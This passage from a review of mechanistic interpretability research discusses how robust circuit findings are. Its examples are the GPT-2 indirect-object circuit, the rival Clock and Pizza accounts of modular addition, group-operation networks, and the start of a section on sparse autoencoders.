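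A circuit that researchers have examined in only one network may also have these advantages, but nobody can know until they look for it in others. This often takes little effort for small open models, since developers have published several sizes of GPT-2 and many training checkpoints of Pythia. A team that has spent months on a circuit in GPT-2 Small could start by looking for it in GPT-2 Medium.

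## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explained how the model does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads. Other teams have since tested the circuit many times, and it has failed some of the tests.

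The team chose the task partly because a person can write down a method that solves it: list the names so far, cross out any that appear twice, and output the one left over. They built prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. They measured the gap with the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. The scores are logarithmic, so the right name was typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

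### What the heads do

In the example sentence, the main heads work in this order:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, together with the previous token heads that feed them, obtain the same position by another route.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up what the earlier heads recorded at the second "John". Their output makes later heads attend less to "John".
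3. Also at the final "to", three name mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary".

The circuit also has two negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to, and eight backup name movers, which copy the right name only when the ordinary name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to one chosen destination and leaves its other connections alone. They then tested most of the roles separately. Given a name to attend to, each name mover put that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

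The researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by altering the S-inhibition heads directly. Using outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. The induction heads in this circuit therefore pass on a position instead of continuing a pattern. This was a new role for induction heads, and the researchers did not work out how they perform it.

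When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, they were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for the heads that had taken over and identified eight backup heads, only four of which closely resemble ordinary name movers. They speculate that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, and that the negative name movers help the model hedge, which lowers its loss when it is wrong.

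### The original tests

To run the circuit alone, the team replaced the output of every other head with its average over prompts that use the same template but mention three unrelated people. This mean ablation removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps what the prompts share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name should come next. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which gives a faithfulness of 87%. The right name went from being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one to about 22 times as likely.

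That figure also depends on the model's MLP blocks, all of which the team left running alongside the 26 heads. The model can't do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer, and the explanation still doesn't cover what they contribute.

A circuit can also be faithful but leave out something the model uses. If a model had two parallel circuits for the same job, either one would score well alone. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results:

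incompleteness = | logit difference of circuit without K − logit difference of model without K |

Here K is any set of heads in the circuit. The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class, such as all the name movers. But when the team built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) The circuit and the model can therefore behave very differently once certain heads are removed, and the team could not say what most of those sets had in common.

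The third test, minimality, is whether every head is necessary. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make this one matter. With that set removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case. This standard is lenient because the team could choose a different set for each head.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so the faithfulness score was no reason to prefer the published one. But the smaller circuit did worse on the completeness test, where removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

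### One circuit, several scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven circuit studies and found that no two had used quite the same method of ablation. They then repeated the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit with small, reasonable changes. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from a single other prompt instead of an average, and it also fell when they ablated at every word instead of only where the circuit description allows it. Wang and colleagues had computed the average from about seven prompts per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more.

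The original paper describes connections between heads but tests whole heads. Miller and colleagues ran the version of the test that best matches the published hypothesis, keeping only the described connections at the described words. The median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit typically gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports a score above 100%, with a faithfulness of 348% for a circuit on another task.

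The choice of ablation changes the score, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 points on one prompt. The circuit's heads contribute 3 points, and a head outside the circuit contributes 1. A second outside component signals that a name should come next. Without this signal, the circuit's heads would contribute 1 point instead of 3.

- With mean ablation, the outside head's average favours neither name, so its point disappears. The signal is the same in every prompt, so it survives. The circuit scores 3/4, or 75%.
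- With zero ablation, the point and the signal both disappear. The circuit scores 1/4, or 25%.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if they take that decision as given. A reader who sees only "75% faithful" can't tell which task the circuit performs.

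Even with one method of ablation, the score depends on how researchers average it. Here are two more invented prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average of the logit differences | 2.25 | 2.25 | 100% |

Averaging the two percentages instead gives 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gives the lower score on their data. In the example, averaging first makes the circuit look perfect, although it matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. Scores this large can occur when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

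Even when it is used only to compare two circuits, the faithfulness score can favour the worse one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, swapped some of the published circuit's connections for others to make rival circuits of the same size. They judged each circuit by how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. The published circuit did so 99% of the time. When they compared it with its rivals, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 33.9% of pairs with mean ablation, 4.4% with activations from other prompts, and 3.9% with zero ablation.

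Geng and colleagues also used activations from other prompts when they collected the circuits' answers, so their measure may be biased toward that method. Such a bias can't explain why zero ablation did equally well. But zero ablation was wrong in 19.5% of comparisons between two rivals, so it isn't a safe choice either.

### Formal hypothesis tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed three statistical tests based on what an ideal circuit should do. The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. After the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. Every connection in the circuit should matter more than one added at random.

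The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests. Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three, so passing is possible, and an induction circuit from a toy model passed two. The first test is very strict, however. A circuit that reproduced 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail it, because it would score below the full model every time.

Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests, in which the circuit only had to beat random circuits drawn from the same trained model. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's connections, so it was not a product of chance.

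About 20% of the circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the original minimality result, because Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than connections, and they could remove other heads before testing each one. A backup head passes that test easily, even though it may do almost nothing in the intact circuit.

Shi and colleagues removed parts of the model by patching in activations from altered prompts, and found that removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. Patching the whole model produces its answer to the altered prompt, but patching only the circuit creates a mixture of activations that no prompt would produce. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

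### Patching a direction instead of a head

Some researchers want to locate information more precisely than in a whole head. For example, they might look for the direction that carries the position of the first "John" and patch only the activation's component along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

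The arithmetic works with just two numbers. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 or −1 depending on which name occurs twice, but no later part of the model reads it. The second number would change the output, but is 0 on every ordinary prompt. A researcher has an activation of (−1, 0), takes (1, 0) from another prompt, and patches along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally:

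(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch sets the second number to 1, which changes the output. It does this by using a number the model ignores to switch on a normally dormant pathway, so the diagonal only seems to carry the information the model uses. Patching the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and correctly left the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, but think patching directions can still be useful if researchers supply further evidence. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. They also say the examples have helped the field.

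The reply is a good reason to be careful with the word "illusion", but a changed output still isn't enough evidence on its own. The dispute hardly affects the original indirect-object circuit, because Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of whole heads and separated names from positions by changing the prompts.

### When software finds the circuit

Researchers now often use software to search for circuits, which makes it cheap to repeat a search and see whether the same circuit turns up. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for the indirect-object task and two others. They resampled their prompts 100 times, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and compared the resulting circuits:

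overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Under resampling, circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small had an average overlap of 0.67. Two circuits of 20 connections have that overlap if they share 16 of their 24 distinct connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, so this one falls short. The newer model Llama 3.2 1B had a lower overlap of 0.39. On newly generated or reworded prompts, the overlap for GPT-2 Small was 0.88 to 0.89.

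The search settings mattered even more. One version of the search found only five connections in GPT-2 Small, and just one of them was in the 20-connection circuit that several other versions found. The five-connection circuit gave different answers from the model on 10% of prompts, and the 20-connection circuit did on 11%, so two circuits with little overlap can fit the same behaviour about equally well. These results come from automated searches and don't show that Wang and colleagues would have found different heads by hand with different prompts.

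In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using five newer models and six tasks, including the indirect-object task, addition and science questions. When they built circuits from heads and blocks of neurons, most of the same parts recurred from prompt to prompt. But with one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but few of the same neurons recurred.

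Changing the search method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks found circuits with an overlap of 0.56. Li and Subramani found that the parts shared across tasks were mostly blocks of neurons, which Wang and colleagues had left out of their circuit, so the 26 heads may still be specific to the task.

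The measured overlap between circuits also depends on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Circuits from two versions of a transformer overlapped heavily when they compared lists of the ten highest-scoring heads, but the overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections. The overlap in heads also fell sharply when they broke ties in the scores at random instead of by a fixed rule.

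Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy. Their program runs a search many times, each time on a random subset of the prompts, and makes a decision about a connection only if nearly all runs agree. A theorem then guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, how many prompts someone could add, remove or swap without changing those decisions:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

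Here τ is the share of runs that must agree and p is the chance of dropping each prompt from a run. If both are 0.9, the guarantee covers any four changes to the prompts. On language tasks, including the indirect-object one, the method removed up to 80% of connections with no loss of accuracy. But the guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, so a researcher who switches to another ablation method or search algorithm may still get a different circuit.

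### Many circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason to think that two searches may return different connections without either being wrong. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They ran a search on common tokens, rare tokens and those in between, in five sizes of the Pythia model, and obtained 75 circuits.

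Searches on common and rare tokens returned different connections, which made the circuits look specialised. But connections found only in the rare-token circuit also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The team could also swap internal activations between common and rare tokens. To check their tests, they trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms, and the tests detected the difference.

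Bayat Makou and colleagues compare the extra connections to Gould and Lewontin's spandrels. When connections do nearly the same job, small differences in the input determine which ones the search selects. A researcher who explained why rare words need their own circuit would be telling a just-so story about a by-product of the search.

This softens the criticism of unstable circuits. An overlap of 0.67 on the indirect-object task may mean that the software selects different but interchangeable connections while the mechanism stays the same. Nobody has shown this for that task, though, since the study covered copying and, more briefly, subject-verb agreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Franco and colleagues, who found that the circuits for single indirect-object prompts fall into families. Some of the variation may therefore reflect real differences between templates.

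The argument doesn't support faithfulness scores. In the copying task, keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But Miller and colleagues had found that the indirect-object circuit scored higher when they kept only the selected connections. Readers therefore can't correct for this choice by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

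If many sets of connections implement one mechanism, a list of 26 heads is only one way to describe it. The claim that the model finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other is more likely to last. The re-tests all indicate that a list of parts means little unless researchers also report how they chose the prompts, ablated the other parts and compared the results.

### Which charge fits

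The cherry-picking critique applies to the choice of task, since the team knew a method for it in advance, as with curves. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reuses the task for similar reasons of convenience, namely that the answer is a single token and the templates vary in controlled ways. Finding a fairly tidy circuit for this task is little evidence of how many of GPT-2 Small's other behaviours have one. The templates were also narrow, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. Within the task, though, Wang and colleagues searched all the heads and published the removals that made their circuit look worst.

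"Interpretability in the Wild" states its main explanation precisely enough for other people to show where it fails, so the explanation is not a just-so story. The paper also uses it to make a prediction. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The paper concedes that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. Its guess that dropout led to the backup heads is closer to a just-so story, but someone could test it by training GPT-2 small without dropout and looking for those heads.

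The evidence on the stamp-collecting critique is mixed. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the output, but some of them didn't attend to the names. Tigges and colleagues found that the circuits for this task and others keep the same general method across model sizes. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues' finding that in GPT-2 Medium the indirect-object circuit shares 78% of its heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. This overlap suggests a general mechanism, but Li and Subramani warn that two circuits may share parts simply because every task needs them.

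The circuit has most commonly been used as a benchmark for software that searches for circuits. Developers often check how many of the circuit's connections their programs recover. Miller and colleagues warn that this comparison can mislead if the program and the original study ablate in different ways. The comparison also penalizes programs that correctly leave out dispensable connections, which make up about a fifth of those in the benchmark.

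## Modular addition and rival accounts of the same network

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how neural networks do modular addition, sometimes about the same trained networks. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Researchers who want a complete explanation of a network often study this task, and it should give case studies their best chance of settling how a network works. Mathematicians fully understand the task, and a network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. No one can check the indirect-object circuit on every sentence GPT-2 Small might receive.

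### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs of numbers modulo 113. It quickly memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues then took the trained network apart and concluded that it adds in three steps. It repeats them for several frequencies k, with w = 2πk/113:

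1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The point for a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and likewise for b.
2. It combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and adds up these scores across the frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only at the right answer. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the lowest frequency gives each c a score of cos(2π(9 − c)/7), and the next frequency doubles the angle:

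| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Both waves peak at 2 but have different runners-up, so adding them increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single wave would hardly be usable, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The network used five frequencies.

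Nanda and colleagues had four kinds of evidence. The network's weights and activations rise and fall regularly as the input numbers change. The weights that turn neurons into scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. Finally, removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. When the team removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than it would have by giving every number the same probability.

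The team also used the algorithm to track training, much as Saphra recommends. The wave circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Few case studies have evidence this good. Within months, though, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in another way. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), which a transformer can do with its attention heads. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59 with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. These networks also placed the numbers on circles and learned the task perfectly.

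Zhong and colleagues proposed that such a network takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the disc it lies in, as if the disc were a pizza. The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the centre, where all the slices meet. Modulo 7, for instance, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both equal 2. At the lowest frequency, the Clock gives 2 a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 and only 0.22 for 3 + 6.

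The fixed-attention network's scores showed this pattern. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. Its accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. A standard transformer showed no such dependence on the difference. When the team trained networks with attention strengths between fixed and standard, they found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock.

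The Clock formula's 75% shows how well a wrong formula can fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial scores, where the waves of the Clock explain 81% of the variance in pure Pizza scores, and the reverse is also true. Nanda and colleagues reported that their formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's scores. That is strong evidence, but they had no rival formula to compare it with.

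Neither algorithm covers most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the team left for later study.

### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers with overlapping teams argue that the Clock and the Pizza differ less than they seem to. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one network of each kind published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the signals entering them. In both networks, these signals formed a flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. This is what the Pizza should produce, whereas the Clock should produce a ring. After studying hundreds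 of newly trained networks, the team concluded that both kinds use the same algorithm and that the pure Clock doesn't arise in practice.

Their own measurements leave some doubt. The two kinds of network differed slightly but significantly in which inputs activated their neurons most. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures still separated the two groups well, though not perfectly. In networks with standard attention, a few neurons also followed a + b directly, as the Clock requires. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* depend even less on the difference between the inputs than Zhong and colleagues' Clock network did.

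Part of the disagreement is about which part of the network to examine. Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza algorithm by the network's output scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the inputs to the neurons in the middle of the network. Two networks can be nearly identical in the middle and still differ at the output, so both groups may be right about what they measured.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look for common ground in a more abstract description. By the Chinese remainder theorem, certain sets of remainders identify a number within a given range. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. McCracken and colleagues think that each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and that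 the right answer is the one in all the groups.

They first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus has suitable factors, and early results fit this. But the networks often had only one frequency that matched the factors, alongside others that didn't, and the neurons behaved alike in both cases. The team therefore loosened the hypothesis to an "approximate" theorem, which comes close to the story-swapping that Gould and Lewontin criticised. The team could test the looser version, though, because it implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The counts in Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks did grow that way. But such a general description leaves out whatever distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza.

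McCracken and colleagues also corrected a detail in the account by Nanda and colleagues, who had modelled neurons with formulas that include products of waves. A simpler formula, which adds one wave for *a* to one wave for *b*, fits the first-layer neurons better.

### Two explanations of the same shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another example is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. For the card shuffles, the network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other.

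Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the wave algorithm to all such tasks. A representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. If ρ(x) is the matrix for x, the network gives each candidate answer z this score:

score = trace of ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and the score is highest when z is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2cos θ, so the formula reduces to the Clock. Chughtai and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence, including that the scores matched the formula. The representations a network learned varied between training runs.

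In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup for shuffles of five and six cards and found a different algorithm. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset, a block of shuffles with something in common. The simplest blocks are the even and odd shuffles, which take an even or odd number of swaps. One neuron receives +1 if the first shuffle is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the second shuffle. The two signals cancel when both shuffles are even or both are odd, which is also when the combined shuffle is even.

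Other neurons do the same for smaller blocks, such as all the shuffles that send card 1 to position 5. Twenty-five such blocks are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles, and the network needs no matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues confirmed their account with interventions. But comparing it with the earlier account took so much effort that they thought it "incredibly difficult" to be confident about such work, even on a task this simple.

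Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the interventions could not establish whether a network uses the coset algorithm. When they repeated the interventions on a network that could not be using it, the results still favored that algorithm. They wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would fail, so they chose mathematical proof.

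Their program takes a network's weights and an explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. For any pair of shuffles where the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. Anyone can get the exact accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a good guarantee faster.

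Across 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, trying every pair took 2.2 seconds on average. The coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0%. A check based on a new explanation by Wu and colleagues took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. The team inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not follow the explanation. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

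The new explanation builds on both earlier ones. Every network Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that used a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and were roughly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. But Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and the coset account left many weights unspecified. Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices permute a small set of vectors. For shuffles of four cards, one such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron.

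The new explanation also accounts for a previously unexplained result. For five cards, networks learn one of two representations of the same size much more often than the other. According to the explanation, the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. Nobody designed the explanation to account for this difference, so the fact that it does is good evidence for it.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account. The guarantee depends on how the explanation is translated from words into a calculation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may have been too pessimistic. McCracken and colleagues say the coset result refutes Chughtai and colleagues' claim of a universal algorithm, but the proofs suggest that each side had found part of the same mechanism.

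A more complicated account replaced even the well-supported one from Nanda and colleagues. Researchers could correct the earlier account because it was written as a formula. The Clock formula implies that the score of the right answer doesn't depend on the difference between the inputs, and Zhong and colleagues found networks in which it does. A vaguer account, such as "the network adds by moving around a circle", fits the Clock and the Pizza equally well, so no experiment on either would have contradicted it. The formula's precision made the account easier to correct, but it didn't stop people from believing that the account held for more networks than it did.

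### How many explanations fit?

Researchers could separate the Clock from the Pizza because the two give different scores. But sometimes several explanations pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

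They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute this in more than one way. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each input being 1 while the other is 0. The network was small enough for the team to list all its circuits.

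Starting from circuits, they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. Starting from algorithms, they tested just two and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons. In each of these, changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms passed, so even this causal test could not show which one the network uses.

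When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

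These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two explanations count as different if they assign the same logic gate to different neurons, and Bayat Makou and colleagues have shown that many circuits can share one mechanism. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases in which a wrong explanation could fail. But the two algorithms that passed take different intermediate steps. A researcher who had thought of only one of them would have seen it score perfectly and had no reason to look for the other.

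Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if people only need to predict or control a network. For those who want a single explanation, they recommend using several kinds of test instead of one score, and criteria that also account for the parts a circuit leaves out. Some of the team later ran the resampling tests on the indirect-object circuit.

### Why networks learn waves

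Theorists have tried to explain why waves appear at all. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which network has the largest margin for a given size of weights. The margin is how far the right answer outscores the best wrong answer, and they fixed the size because a network can increase its margin just by enlarging all its weights. For a simple network whose neurons square their inputs, they proved that each neuron in the largest-margin solution follows a single frequency and that the neurons together cover every frequency. For other groups, each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

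This derivation is a good answer to the charge of stamp collecting, and an example of the solvable cases that Simon and colleagues want theorists to study. But the proof uses an unusual measure of the size of the weights and needs at least 4(p − 1) neurons for addition modulo p, or 448 for p = 113. It also predicts that a network will use all 56 available frequencies, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. McCracken and colleagues found that either letting a network learn its own input representation or adding another layer reduces the number to a handful, but they don't know why.

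A proof about the best possible network also doesn't show that training will find it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed training and found that one frequency comes to dominate each neuron. This is the frequency that happens to start out strong and with its input and output waves well aligned, because it then grows exponentially faster than the others. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but neurons that share a frequency end up with their waves evenly shifted relative to each other, so their errors cancel. A related theory in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the frequencies appear one after another during training.

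Memana (2026) shows in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a network with only one neuron need not settle on one frequency. This doesn't contradict Morwani and colleagues, whose theorem requires many neurons, but it means that training on this task doesn't always produce single-frequency neurons.

The wave account has also helped explain networks trained on modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that these networks seemed to use every frequency, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the order in which the researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. To multiply 2 by 6, one can write them as 3² and 3³, add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication thus becomes addition, and when the numbers are listed in this new order,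 one can see that the network uses only a few frequencies.

Language models use waves too, but not necessarily the same algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months, which wrap around as in modular addition. Small transformers can learn to compute such sums in one step, but Llama first adds the numbers in base 10, with the help of waves, and then converts the total into an hour, day or month.

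## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and other selected examples

Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in March 2024, is far larger than the networks that do modular addition. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from the model and described a small number in detail, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that became widely known. Because the team had millions of features to choose from, how it chose its examples affects how well they represent the rest.

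### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a small model that Anthropic had studied earlier, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. The directions overlap slightly, but this causes little confusion if only a few features are active at once.

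A sparse autoencoder is a separate two-layer network that tries to recover these directions. Its first layer reads the model's activations at one point and calculates a strength for every feature in a large dictionary, with zero as the minimum. Its second layer uses those strengths to rebuild the activations:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed list of numbers, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength on the current token. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

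loss = reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

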